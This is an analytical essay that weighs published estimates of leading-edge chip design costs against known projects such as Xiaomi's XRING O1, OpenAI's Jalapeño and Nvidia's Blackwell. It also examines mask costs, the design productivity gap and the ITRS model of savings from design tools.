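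TSMC's figures also suggest that the estimates are too high. The company expected more than 400 new tape-outs on its 7nm and 6nm processes by the end of 2022, and 150 on 5nm and 4nm. According to a participant in Hanson's thread, people had once said that only seven companies could afford 7nm. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* that customers had taped out four times as many 2nm designs as they had 3nm designs at the same stage.

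These numbers show that more than a handful of companies can afford advanced chips, but they are weak evidence of what a design costs, because companies will pay a high price if they expect enough revenue. In 2014, Drew Wingard of Sonics told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip company could never earn a return on a $500 million design. But the same price might look cheap to a company that sells a $600 device if the chip increased sales by 10%. Much of the growth in tape-outs could come from companies that sell devices rather than chips.

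The experienced designer in the forum gave a rule of thumb that lifetime sales should be at least five times the design cost, and preferably ten. A $75 million design would need $375 million to $750 million in sales, and a $725 million design would need $3.6 billion to $7.3 billion. The designer had often seen companies cancel technically sound projects because the expected sales were too low. A count of completed designs omits canceled projects, so it can grow even while high costs exclude many smaller markets.

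TechInsights itself later found, in *Leading-Edge Design Completions Soaring in 2025*, that early adopters were producing leading-edge designs more slowly than at previous nodes because of complexity, cost and longer design cycles, though it forecast a 3% increase in completed designs.

Past warnings may also not have come true because companies acted on them. In *The R&D Crisis redux*, Hutcheson (2025) recalls predicting about 20 years earlier that research and development costs would bankrupt the industry unless it changed course, and says the industry avoided this through collaboration and consolidation. In chip design, licensed IP similarly spreads the cost of one block over many customers.

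### What the low totals may leave out

Defenders of the high estimates can reply that a start-up's budget leaves out some of what it takes to create a successful chip, such as the work of founders, who may take little or no pay. The founders' work is a small omission, since five unpaid founders working for three years would add about $4 million at $280,500 a year for a chip designer's pay and overhead.

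Continued software development is a much larger cost. SemiAnalysis says the $50 million to $75 million covers the start-ups' software, but customers expect a company to keep improving its compiler and libraries after the chip ships. A team of 100 programmers would cost $84 million over three years, more than the entire original budget. Not every start-up needs such a team, and some of its work would also benefit the next chip.

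A failed first version could also raise the start-ups' costs by between a quarter and a half. If a team of 50 spends six months on a major revision, its pay, overhead and tools cost $10 million, and a full new mask set adds $10 million to $15 million. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many versions its range includes. Few chips go into production from their first version, so a total that covers only one version is likely to be too low.

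The start-up pays only a share of its IP suppliers' development costs, through license fees. A physical design contractor may also charge less up front and recover the difference through a higher price per chip, which moves part of the design cost into the manufacturing cost.

SemiAnalysis accepts that some chips are expensive to design. In 2026, Wong and colleagues, writing for the firm, described companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a new SoC with no guarantee that it would work. Shilov, who criticized the $725 million estimate, also writes that large companies spend hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on platforms. Nvidia, for instance, pays first for a new architecture and then for the individual chips that use it.

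### Disagreements about definitions and about facts

Much of the dispute disappears once both sides specify the chip and the company. A start-up that licenses most of its design from a supplier can spend $60 million at 7nm, while a company that develops a larger chip and all its software from scratch spends $250 million. Whether to count the supplier's work depends on the purpose of the estimate. An investor needs to know what the start-up will pay, but an estimate of the total engineering in a chip should include a share of the supplier's hours.

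It is unclear whether the IBS figures are averages or maximums. Semiconductor Industry Watch quotes Handel Jones as saying that the average cost of a 28nm design is $40 million, but that a 3nm design will cost "as much as" $590 million. ETNews described the same series as maximum costs. A large number of cheap start-up chips would show that the figures are too high if they are averages, but not if they are maximums.

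Other disagreements are about facts, such as how many person-years the start-ups used and how many versions they made. It is also unclear whether IBS cut its 16/14nm estimate because it had overestimated the work or because it based the new one on a different chip. Only data from real projects could answer these questions, and companies rarely publish any.

The chip industry had the same argument in 2011 over a widely used ITRS slide on SoC design costs. Semico's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports that several people at that year's Design Automation Conference said the slide relied on one company's data for a single design. Semico wanted to know whether this had been the company's first project on the node, whether the chip was unusually large or fast, how many programmers had worked on it, and how much code they had reused. It explained that better data were scarce because a competitor who knew a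 company's design costs could estimate its manufacturing costs, and from those the lowest price the company could afford to charge.

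## What known chip projects spent and how many people they used

Companies that disclose anything about a chip project usually give the spending of a whole division, the size of a team on one date or the time between two milestones. None of these can be compared directly with an estimate for one design. Of the companies with recent projects, the phone maker Xiaomi has disclosed the most about spending and OpenAI the most about time. Both companies' chips use 3nm processes, but their disclosures lead to very different conclusions about what a design costs.

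### Xiaomi's phone chip

Xiaomi launched the XRING O1, an SoC for phones and tablets, in May 2025. TSMC makes it on N3E, one of its 3nm processes. Notebookcheck gives its area as 114.7 mm², about the same as Apple's A18 Pro, and zhangxinyue (2025) reports in TMTPost that the chip has 19 billion transistors.

Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said that the company had invested more than 13.5 billion yuan in the XRing O1 by the end of April 2025, after more than four years of work, and that its chip team had 2,500 people (China Daily, *XRing O1 result of $1.9b investment by tech major seeking semiconductor edge*, 2025). Reuters' *Xiaomi has started mass producing self-developed Xring O1 chip* (2025) converted the sum to $1.87 billion and also described it as the cost of developing the chip. If that were right, the O1 would have cost about three times what IBS estimates for a 3nm design.

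But Xiaomi almost certainly spent the money on more than one chip. It launched the XRING T1 alongside the O1. The T1 is a smartwatch chip with the company's first 4G modem, which connects the device to the mobile network. Designing a modem is a large project in itself. By April 2025 the team was probably also working on the O1's successor, the XRING O3, which Xiaomi launched in August 2026.

A Wccftech headline gave an even larger figure for the cost of developing the O1, $14.5 billion. That is 105 billion yuan, nearly eight times what Lei said the chip had cost. Gizmochina (2026) describes the 105 billion yuan as Xiaomi's spending on all core technology over five years.

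Headcount is just as easy to misuse. Multiplying 2,500 people by four years gives 10,000 person-years, but Xiaomi only restarted its work on large chips in 2021 and can't have had 2,500 people from the first day. The budget gives a better estimate. The Asia Business Daily's *No Mistake from China?* reports that Xiaomi's chip R&D budget for 2025 was more than 6 billion yuan, which allows this calculation:

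6 billion yuan ÷ 2,500 people = 2.4 million yuan per person-year (about $332,000)

13.5 billion yuan ÷ 2.4 million yuan = about 5,600 person-years

A team that grew steadily from zero to 2,500 people over four years would have worked 5,000 person-years, so the two methods give roughly the same result. The rate of 2.4 million yuan covers everything in the budget, including pay, software licenses, IP and masks. The calculation assumes this rate was the same in earlier years.

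By August 2026, Xiaomi had spent more than 20 billion yuan on its chips and had more than 3,000 chip designers, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi Launches Xring O3 Chip Reportedly Built on TSMC 3nm*, which cites Reuters. *Xiaomi doubles down on in-house chips with Xring O3, O100, and D100* (Xiao, 2026) gives a lower figure of more than 18 billion yuan. The higher figure seems more likely, since spending at the 2025 budget for the 16 months to August 2026 would have brought the total to 21.5 billion.

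That money paid for at least five chips: the O1, T1, O3, O100 and D100. If the 20 billion yuan is divided equally among them, each chip cost 4 billion yuan (about $560 million) and took about 1,700 person-years. The average cost is slightly below the $581 million to $650 million that IBS and Marvell have given for 3nm since 2020.

The O1 probably cost more than this average, because it is much more complex than a watch chip and Xiaomi had to build up its team while designing it. But some of the money must have gone to chips that Xiaomi hasn't announced, which would lower the average, to $400 million if there were two and each used a full share. The O1 plausibly cost between $560 million, the five-chip average, and $1.87 billion, the whole amount spent by April 2025. That range corresponds to 1,700 to 5,600 person-years. The O1 cost less than the IBS estimates only if it used less than about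 a third of the $1.87 billion.

Xiaomi spent this much even though it bought important parts of the chip. Arm supplied the processor cores and the graphics unit, and Notebookcheck found that the ten-core processor takes up most of the die. TechInsights' *Xiaomi Unveils XRING O1 in Flagship 15S Pro* (2025) reports that the phone also needs a separate 5G modem, which MediaTek supplied. IBS, by contrast, assumes that a company develops all of its own IP. Xiaomi's total is therefore high for the amount of hardware it designed itself, which suggests that much of the money went into building an organization that could design several generations of chips.

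Manufacturing charges account for very little of what Xiaomi spent on its chip project. Its first 3nm tape-out cost $20 million, according to DigiTimes' *How a US$20M TSMC tape-out led to Xiaomi's 3nm breakthrough*, or about 1% of the project's spending by April 2025. Even five such tape-outs would have made up only about 5%.

Xiaomi's spending is also a poor guide to the minimum such a chip requires, because the company doesn't seem to expect an early return. Xiaomi had shipped just over a million devices with the O1, including about 150,000 phones, according to an August 2026 report carried by Euronext. Spread over a million devices, 13.5 billion yuan comes to 13,500 yuan each, ten times the average price of a Xiaomi phone. eWeek suggests that the company wants more control over how its hardware and software work together, and more bargaining power with chip suppliers. Lei also had a reason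 to announce a large number, since it shows customers and investors that Xiaomi is serious about chips.

### OpenAI's accelerator

OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with far fewer people. Jalapeño is an accelerator for inference, which means running AI models that have already been trained. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes a compute die on TSMC's N3P process and a smaller input/output die on N3E. The compute die is roughly 850 mm², which is about the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure and more than seven times the area of the XRING O1.

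OpenAI has not said what its first custom chip cost. Its chip team had roughly 20 engineers in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024), citing Reuters. By February 2025 it had 40, according to The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, a reprint of the Reuters report that put the cost of an ambitious AI chip at $500 million.

The length of OpenAI's Jalapeño project depends on where the count starts. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. ServeTheHome's report on the company's conference presentation, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), says the nine months began with the first RTL and the architecture dates from late 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024, to the tape-out in November 2025.

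The 16 months matter more for estimating effort, because OpenAI was paying architects before anyone wrote RTL. The table's estimate of in-house work assumes that the team started from zero in July 2024, grew steadily between the known dates and then stayed at 40 people.

| Period | Months | Average team | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2024 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
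| February to October 2025 | 9 | 40 | 360 |
| Total | 16 | 31 | 490 |

The total of 490 person-months is about 41 person-years, but the team probably kept growing after February. If it had reached 200 people by tape-out, it would have averaged 120 over the last nine months, and the total would be about 101 person-years.

Some of this work may not have gone into Jalapeño. In February 2025, Reuters' sources said that OpenAI would finalize the design of a training-focused chip within a few months. Jalapeño is designed for inference, and OpenAI says its RTL was only just starting then. OpenAI may have changed its plans and dropped some of the earlier work, which would still have been part of the cost of getting to a first chip.

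A larger omission from the 40-person headcount for OpenAI's team is the engineers at Broadcom, which develops custom chips with other companies. OpenAI credits Broadcom with "silicon implementation", a term that normally includes physical design, and with networking technology. Another company, Celestica, worked on the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom. Dividing the work on the whole chip by OpenAI's headcount therefore makes each of its engineers look far more productive than they were.

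Broadcom's part has to be estimated from similar work. If it assigned an average of 100 to 200 engineers for the nine months between first RTL and tape-out, they would have added 75 to 150 person-years. The project as a whole would then have taken between about 115 and 250:

- **Low:** 41 person-years at OpenAI + 75 at Broadcom = 116
- **High:** 101 person-years at OpenAI + 150 at Broadcom = 251

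This comes to between $60 million and $135 million at Gartner's 7nm rate of $542,000 per person-year, which also covers masks and IP. Experienced engineers at OpenAI probably cost much more than Gartner assumed, and Broadcom charges more than its costs. Doubling the rate to allow for both raises the top of the range to about $270 million.

The IBS estimate is hard to reconcile with what is known about the team. At Gartner's rate, $581 million pays for about 1,070 person-years, or an average of 800 people over 16 months. OpenAI's team averaged about 31 people in the low case and 76 in the high case, so Broadcom would have needed more than 700 engineers on this one chip. Even at twice Gartner's rate, it would have needed more than 300. Broadcom is large enough to assign that many, but that would be a lot for a chip built largely from repeated units.

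Some costs fall outside this range. Shan and colleagues report that a second version of the chip, B0, was already being manufactured in August 2026 and would deliver about 25% more performance per watt. According to The Edge Malaysia, a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars, so B0 adds at least that much, plus the cost of engineering. OpenAI also pays for some of Broadcom's work through the price of each chip. Broadcom's profit margins are lower than Nvidia's but still high, according to Shan and colleagues, and part of that margin pays for circuits that Broadcom developed earlier and sells to several customers.

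The figures above also exclude software engineers outside the chip team. OpenAI had no software for its own hardware and had to write everything from the chip's basic routines to the system that serves AI models. It used its own models for part of this work and to help design the chip, so a company without them might have needed more people.

Using later headcounts would make the estimate less accurate. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the second generation is deep in development and the third is taking shape. Attributing the whole 2026 team to Jalapeño would therefore repeat the mistake reporters made with Xiaomi.

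OpenAI is also an unusually successful case. Its team included engineers who had worked on Google's accelerators, and The Edge Malaysia notes that Microsoft and Meta had struggled for years to produce satisfactory chips. The industry's cost of getting a good chip includes what those companies spent on disappointing designs. The same article says OpenAI would have to hire hundreds of engineers to match the programs at Google or Amazon, which design several chips and the systems around them.

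### Nvidia's Blackwell

Nvidia has linked a larger sum to a recent chip than any other company has. In March 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that it had spent roughly $10 billion on research and development for Blackwell, its new generation of AI accelerators. The main chip has 208 billion transistors on two large dies, which TSMC makes on a 4nm-class process from the same family as 5nm. Huang's figure is around 20 times the closest comparison, the IBS estimates of $416 million to $542 million for 5nm.

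At Gartner's rate, $10 billion pays for about 18,000 person-years, or an average of 4,500 people for four years. No single chip needs that many people, but Blackwell is a platform. Its data-center accelerators and several PC graphics chips share an architecture, and Nvidia developed new networking chips, complete server racks and a great deal of software to go with it. Huang did not say which of these the $10 billion includes.

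The figure doesn't show what the main chip cost, but if the chip cost less than the IBS estimate of $416 million, it accounted for less than 4.2% of the total. That is possible if most of the money went to software and systems. It seems unlikely, though, because the whole platform was built around this chip, which had to be better than anything Nvidia's competitors could make.

### Two smaller companies

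Some 7nm chips must cost much less to design than IBS estimates, because Achronix developed one with annual sales of about $100 million. The company makes field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic customers can reconfigure after manufacture. In 2019 it announced the Speedster7t, a 7nm FPGA with fast memory and network interfaces and blocks for machine learning.

SemiWiki's history of Achronix gives no cost or team size for this chip, but its financial figures are enough to set a rough ceiling. Achronix's sales grew by more than 700% in 2017 and passed $100 million, so they can't have been much above $12 million the year before. The company first became profitable early in 2017. If sales stayed at $100 million a year for three years and Achronix spent a generous 40% of them on development, it had $120 million for all its development, including its design software and the FPGA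 blocks it licenses to other chip companies. That is enough for 300 person-years at $400,000 each.

Investors could have added to this, and some work on the chip may have continued after 2019. Still, Achronix would have needed at least twice as much to pay for a design at IBS's 2018 estimate of $298 million. The chip cost less because an FPGA consists mostly of one small pattern of logic repeated many times, and because Achronix had already developed its core as a separate IP block, with a version for TSMC's 7nm process.

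The company's earlier chips show how small a team can be when a design is this regular. Its four founders were the only staff for the first two years, when it taped out a 180nm prototype, so that chip took at most eight person-years. Achronix moved to Silicon Valley in 2006 and launched its first commercial FPGA, at 65nm, in September 2008. By the time it abandoned that product line, it had nearly 100 people. If it grew steadily from four people to 100 over the two years before the launch, it used about 104 person-years, and at most 200. These figures include all employees, even those in sales.

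These figures leave out Achronix's suppliers. Achronix paid Snowbush to develop the high-speed interface, licensed other blocks from True Circuits and worked with eSilicon, a contract design firm. SemiWiki says that established FPGA makers needed thousands of people to do what Achronix did with nearly 100, but those companies also supported a wide range of products and many more customers.

Achronix's next generation of chip took much longer and cost much more than the company had planned. Achronix was the first customer to use Intel's 22nm process, which had its own design tools and rules. The figures that start-ups quote while they are still raising money may also be too low.

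Start-ups' headcounts leave out the kind of work that contract design firms such as Sondrel do. Sondrel (2020) announced the tape-out of a 500 mm² image-processing chip for a customer. Up to 200 engineers worked on it at a time. The chip uses TSMC's 16nm process, so it can't be used to check the estimates for 7nm and below, but it shows how many people the integration and layout of a large chip can require.

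Sondrel had to place 300 million cells in the design, but the placement software could handle only about 3 million at a time, so it had to divide the design into at least 100 blocks. It arranged the blocks in four levels and shared them among teams in seven locations. With one or two engineers per block, the work would take 100 to 200 people. A final check of the whole layout ran for two days on 25 computers with 600 processors and more than 100 software licenses.

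Sondrel did not say how long the project took. If it lasted one to two years and the average team was half the peak, it used 100 to 200 person-years. At the $397,000 a year that Khazraee and colleagues' figures give for a physical designer in San Diego, including tools, this would cost $40 million to $80 million, though Sondrel had teams in India and China, where engineers are paid less. The customer supplied the image-processing block, about a third of the floor plan, and these estimates exclude its engineers' work.

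This is close to Gartner's estimate of 200 person-years and $80 million for a 14nm chip. The project began as a 28nm design and moved to 16nm when it became clear that the chip would be too large, so Sondrel may have spent some of the effort on work it had to repeat.

### The projects beside the estimates

The table compares each project with the low and high estimates for its node, in millions of dollars. At 7nm, the low figure is what SemiAnalysis' start-ups spent, and at 5nm it is the 2018 press estimate. At 3nm, it is IBS's $650 million, reduced by as much as IBS reduced its 16/14nm figure. The 16nm figures are the actual costs Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2014 and the estimates from Gartner and IBS.

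| Project | Node | Person-years | Project cost | Low estimate | High estimate | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achronix Speedster7t | 7nm | up to about 300 | up to about 120 | 50–75 | 217–298 | Low |
| Nvidia Blackwell, whole platform | 4nm | about 18,000 | 10,000 | 200–250 | 416–542 | Neither; the main chip alone probably high |
| Xiaomi XRING O1 | 3nm | 1,700–5,600 | 560–1,870 | 222 | 581–650 | High, or above it |
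| OpenAI Jalapeño, to first tape-out | 3nm | 115–250 | 60–270 | 222 | 581–650 | Low |
| Sondrel's image processor, without the customer's block | 16nm | 100–200 | 40–80 | 20–50 | 80–106 | High |

Only Xiaomi and Nvidia stated an amount of money, and both amounts cover more than one chip. The other costs are calculated from headcounts or sales, and Jalapeño's depends heavily on a guess about how many engineers Broadcom used. If Broadcom used 500 engineers instead of 100 to 200, the chip would have taken about 415 to 475 person-years and cost $225 million to $260 million at Gartner's rate, or twice that at the higher rate.

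Even so, errors of this kind cannot explain the whole difference between the two 3nm projects. On the ranges in the table, Xiaomi used at least six times as many person-years as OpenAI and Broadcom, for a much smaller die. Jalapeño needed less design work partly because it repeats the same units. Xiaomi also counted the cost of building a chip division, while OpenAI could rely on Broadcom's existing one.

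None of these projects is at 2nm, so we can't use them to check IBS's $725 million estimate directly. But that estimate is only 12% above the one IBS gave for 3nm in 2020, a small difference compared with the gap between Xiaomi's and OpenAI's projects. The budget for a 2nm chip probably depends more on what the company intends to build and how much it can buy from others than on the move from 3nm.

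## How much of the rise comes from the process node and how much from larger designs

Charts of design cost by process node combine two causes of the rise, because the 3nm chip in such a chart uses a newer process and also has far more transistors, blocks and software than the 28nm chip. In 2001, ITRS named these causes silicon complexity and system complexity. Silicon complexity covers the effects of smaller transistors and new materials, which add cost even when a company moves an unchanged design to a new node. System complexity covers the growth in what companies put on a chip, which adds cost even when they stay on an old node.

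### What a newer node adds to an unchanged design

A company that moves a 7nm chip to a 3nm process without changing what the chip does can keep the specification, most of the RTL and most of the tests. But the netlist and the layout use cells from the old process, so engineers have to repeat synthesis, physical design and signoff. Wong and colleagues write that replacing the cell library causes more rework than any other step when a design moves to a new foundry.

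The repeated work is also harder than it was the first time. Smaller shapes come with more design rules, and each rule restricts where the tools can put gates and wires. Engineers must also check more operating conditions, because small variations in manufacturing matter more as transistors shrink. In Wong and colleagues' examples, the chip's two types of transistor can be fast, slow or typical in five combinations, the supply can be at any of three voltages, and the temperature can range from 0°C to 105°C. The wires can also have the highest or lowest expected resistance. Checking both ends of the temperature range in every combination would take 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 timing analyses. Teams usually skip many of these, but fixing a path under one set of conditions can make it fail under another.

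Wire delays also get worse, because thinner wires have more resistance. At 3nm, a long connection that was fast enough at 7nm may need an extra register halfway along. The signal then arrives a clock cycle later, and the team has to verify the logic again.

New kinds of cell give engineers more choices. Designers traditionally built a block from cells of one height, which fit together in even rows. TSMC's 3nm process lets them mix heights, an option called FinFlex. Taller cells have more fins, the ridges of silicon that carry the current, so they are faster but use more power and take up more area. Apple uses a taller combination for its fast processor cores and a denser one for the rest of the chip. At 2nm, TSMC replaces the fins with nanosheets, thin horizontal layers of silicon, and offers several sheet widths for each cell height.

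A company that ignores these options loses part of what it pays the foundry for. SemiAnalysis expected most designs to become only about 30% denser at 3nm, compared with the 56% measured on an Arm processor core. At 30%, each transistor would cost more than before, so companies were changing their designs to avoid this.

Suppliers also have to adapt their licensed blocks to the new process. A digital block's RTL may need few changes, but they have to redesign analog circuits, such as those that drive high-speed interfaces. Wong and colleagues report that suppliers need several months to prepare cell libraries, memories and interface blocks for a new node, which is why foundries give them early access to its design rules.

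The first customers on a node do some of this work more than once. A foundry describes its process in a design kit, a package of rules, transistor models and cell data. Versions 0.1 and 0.3 are based on simulation. Version 0.5 adds measurements from early test chips, and real design work typically begins with it. Version 0.9 covers all the operating conditions, and companies use version 1.0 to tape out production chips. Intel gave customers version 0.5 for its 18A process in March 2023 and version 1.0 in July 2024, so a team that started with 0.5 faced 16 months of changes.

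### What masks cost

Masks are the easiest of these costs to put in dollars. In 2022, SemiAnalysis estimated that a mask set cost hundreds of thousands of dollars from 90nm to 45nm, more than $1 million at 28nm and more than $10 million at 7nm. It expected the price to approach $40 million at 3nm.

More recent figures are lower. In a 2025 Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion, *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, the lithography specialist Harry Levinson cited $10 million to $20 million for a highly complex logic chip. Xiaomi's first 3nm tape-out cost $20 million.

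Mask prices also fall as a node ages. Christopher Progler of Photronics, a mask maker, told the same panel that a 45nm mask set cost over $1 million when the node was new and costs far less now. That would explain why SemiAnalysis gives a lower figure for 45nm, and it suggests that 3nm masks will get cheaper too.

One reason for the increase is that older lithography machines can't print the finest patterns in a single exposure, so foundries must split some layers across two or three masks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura of the software company D2S says some chips needed more than 100 masks before extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines arrived, around the 7nm generation. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength and can print such a layer with one mask. However, an EUV mask costs around six times as much as an older one, according to Levinson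 in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key*. Replacing three older masks with one EUV mask therefore roughly doubles that layer's mask cost, and replacing two roughly triples it.

Masks still account for little of the rise in the high estimates. A 3nm mask set, at $20 million to $40 million, costs $19 million to $39 million more than a 28nm set. In IBS's 2022 series, the cost of a whole design rises about $550 million from 28nm to 3nm, so masks account for 3% to 7% of the increase.

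Mask costs matter much more to a small company. If a mask set had cost $40 million, the start-ups that designed 7nm chips for $50 million to $75 million would have paid $25 million to $30 million more, or at least a third of their budgets. Fujimura says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that a company seeking venture capital for a new AI chip would first prove the design on a cheaper node without EUV.

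### What larger designs add

Putting more on a chip adds work at every stage, even if the process node stays the same. Engineers have to write or license each new block, test it and find room for it on the die. They also have to check that it works with the other blocks. Doubling the number of blocks from 20 to 40 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 190 to 780. Many pairs never exchange data directly, but they may still compete for memory, power or bandwidth on the chip's internal network.

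The effect of larger designs is clearest in software costs, because a programmer's work hardly depends on the process node. According to CDRinfo, Semico estimated that software design costs rose 102% from 40nm to 28nm, while silicon design costs rose 78%.

Software accounts for at least about 40% of the rise in design cost from 28nm to 2nm, based on IBS figures. IBS puts a 2nm chip at $725 million, including about $314 million for software. Marvell's 2022 series, which probably came from IBS, puts a 28nm chip at $43 million. Even if that whole amount had been software, software would still account for about $271 million of the $682 million increase. Masks account for about 6% if a 2nm set costs $40 million, which leaves a little over half for hardware engineering, IP, tools and prototypes. Both the new node and the larger design raise those costs.

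The rest is hard to divide up, as the step from 5nm to 3nm shows. If SemiAnalysis is right about density, a 3nm chip has about 30% more transistors than a 5nm chip of the same area. IBS's 2022 estimate of design cost rises by 42%. If the work grew in proportion to the transistor count, the new node would have added only about 9% (1.42 ÷ 1.30 = 1.09). But engineers may also have become more productive. If output per engineer grew by 20% a year for two years, it rose by 44% in total, more than enough to handle the extra transistors. The whole cost increase would then have to come from the node, software or higher prices.

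### The productivity gap

This dependence on engineers' output is the idea behind the design productivity gap, the difference between how fast chips grow and how fast engineers' output grows. Wong and colleagues write that complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and productivity by about 20%. The effort for each new chip then changes as follows:

1.50 ÷ 1.20 = 1.25

Effort grows by 25% a year, doubles in about three years and rises more than ninefold in ten.

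The 20% figure is about 30 years old. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) includes a chart from a March 1996 review that shows complexity growing by 60% a year and design productivity by 20%. William Spencer, of the American chip industry's research consortium SEMATECH, described this gap as the consensus of a group of design experts. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) reports that SEMATECH issued a similar warning in 1997 but put the growth in manufacturing capability at about 40%. *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, an earlier slide deck by Foster, who works on verification at Siemens EDA, uses different rates and presents them as assumptions.

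| Source | Growth in complexity per year | Growth in productivity per year | Resulting growth in effort | Effort doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Seitz | 60% | 20% | 33% | 2.4 years |
| SEMATECH's 1997 warning, in Foster | 40% | 20% | 17% | 4.5 years |
| Foster's slides, design | 58% | 41% | 12% | 6.1 years |
| Foster's slides, verification | 58% | 25% | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Wong and colleagues | 50% | 20% | 25% | 3.1 years |

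Over ten years, design effort would grow about threefold at 12% a year and more than seventeenfold at 33%.

Gartner's estimates fit the 25% rate well, rising 26% a year from 100 person-years at 28nm, which entered production in 2011, to 500 at 7nm, which followed in 2018. But these estimates are for typical chips, and actual projects fit the rate less well.

Achronix is the best comparison because it made the same kind of chip at both ends of the period. Its 65nm FPGA took about 104 person-years by 2008. If effort had grown 25% a year, its 7nm chip in 2019 would have needed about 1,200 person-years, but the company could afford only about 300. That implies growth of no more than about 10% a year. Both figures are rough, however, and an FPGA repeats one pattern many times.

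Increasing Gartner's figure of 500 person-years by 25% a year from 2018 gives a prediction of about 2,400 for 2025. The range for Xiaomi's 3nm phone chip, 1,700 to 5,600 person-years, includes that prediction. OpenAI and Broadcom probably needed about a tenth of the predicted effort or less for their 3nm chip.

The rate can't have held for 30 years. A project that took 100 person-years in 1996 would have grown to about 80,000 by 2026. At Gartner's cost per person-year, the $10 billion Nvidia spent on the whole Blackwell platform would pay for less than a quarter of that.

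Still, there is good evidence that teams have grown. Collett (2010), in *The rise and fall of productivity*, drew on more than ten years of measurements at Numetrics, a company that compares chip projects. Average team size had risen steadily, which Collett took as proof that productivity was growing more slowly than complexity. The measurements support that conclusion but not any of the rates in the table.

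The rates are misleading partly because they are based on counting each transistor as the same amount of work. Numetrics points out that neither transistor counts nor gate counts accurately reflect differences in complexity between chips.

Foster argues that the industry never felt the gap SEMATECH warned about, and reuse seems to be an important reason. A survey reported by Siemens (2013) found that companies were writing 24% less new verification code than in the previous survey and using 138% more verification components from outside suppliers.

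In verification, the productivity gap may lead to delays and bugs rather than larger teams. Verification Academy's *Breaking the Bottleneck* (2025) credits constrained-random testing and formal methods with keeping the gap from widening, but not with closing it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster says 75% of projects were behind schedule, up from about two-thirds historically, and calls the problem "Productivity Gap 2.0".

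Companies are also designing more chips. Matt Graham of Cadence says in the same article that some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without increasing their staff to match. Such a company is short of engineers even if each chip takes no more work than before.

### What earlier tools saved

According to the 2011 edition of ITRS, designing the hardware for a consumer SoC cost $25.7 million that year, or $39.8 million with software. It estimated that the hardware alone would have cost about $7.7 billion without the advances in design tools and methods made from 1993 to 2009.

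ITRS calculates the labor cost with a simple formula, and tool costs in the same way:

labor cost = cost per engineer per year × gates in the design ÷ gates per engineer per year

At ITRS's request, Gartner's Dataquest unit measured the output of a designer in 1990 at 4,000 gates a year, or about 16,000 transistors. The model multiplies this by a factor for each later advance and reaches 1.2 million gates by 2009. The 2011 chip has 48.9 million gates, which gives two very different estimates of the work:

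- **With the advances:** 48.9 million ÷ 1.2 million = about 41 person-years, or $25.7 million
- **Without them:** 48.9 million ÷ 4,000 = about 12,200 person-years, or $7.7 billion

Both totals come to about $630,000 per person-year, including tools. The imaginary chip costs 300 times as much only because its engineers are 1/300 as productive. The text attributes the saving to seven innovations, but the accompanying table lists nine from this period. All nine are needed to reach a factor of 300.

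The often-repeated comparison, which suggests a 194-fold saving, is less accurate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* compares $7.7 billion without software to about $40 million with software.

Grouping the nine advances shows where the factor of 300 comes from.

| Advance | Years | Multiplies output by |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of small, large and very large blocks | 1997, 1999, 2007 | 18.5 |
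| Many identical cores on one chip | 2009 | 2.0 |
| Engineers who take a block all the way from RTL to layout | 1995 | 1.6 |
| Better design software and modeling | 1993, 2001, 2003, 2005 | 5.0 |
| Total | | 300 |

Removing only the better software and modeling would raise the chip's cost fivefold, to about $130 million. That figure probably understates the tools' value, because they also make reuse easier. For instance, synthesis lets a company use the same RTL on a new process. But most of the $7.7 billion comes from assuming that engineers would have had to design every block again.

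Reuse also saves less than in the model, whose listed costs don't include license fees. Fitting the reused block into a new chip takes effort too. *Effort behind reusing IP blocks is underestimated* (Pele, 2007) reports on a talk by Collett that drew on 1,200 chip projects from more than 35 companies.

The 1990 starting point of 4,000 gates per designer per year is also uncertain. A Japanese working group estimated that a designer produced 360,000 gates of new logic a year in 1999, about six times Dataquest's figure for that year. ITRS argues that using this estimate would widen the gap, which is true if the 1990 figure is right. If Dataquest's method also underestimated 1990 output about sixfold, the chip would have cost about $1.3 billion without the advances. The complaint Semico heard in June 2011 about a chart based on a single design adds to the doubt, though it probably concerned an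 earlier edition.

Nobody would have spent 12,200 person-years designing a consumer chip. ITRS acknowledges that without new tools, companies might have had to make less capable chips. The $7.7 billion is therefore the cost of designing a chip that wouldn't have existed, and the real benefit of the advances is the difference in value between the 2011 chip and the simpler one a company could have afforded without them. As an estimate for the 2011 chip, $7.7 billion could be too low, because the formula leaves out the work of coordinating thousands of engineers.

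The model is more useful for comparing two real dates. The 2001 edition put the cost of designing a chip for a handheld organizer at about $15 million, or $342 million without the advances. The chip had about 3 million gates and, at that year's rate of $462,000 per person-year, took about 33 person-years to design. By 2011, the number of gates had grown more than sixteenfold, but the work had grown only to 41 person-years. That is growth of about 2% a year, far below the 25% that Wong and colleagues' rates imply.

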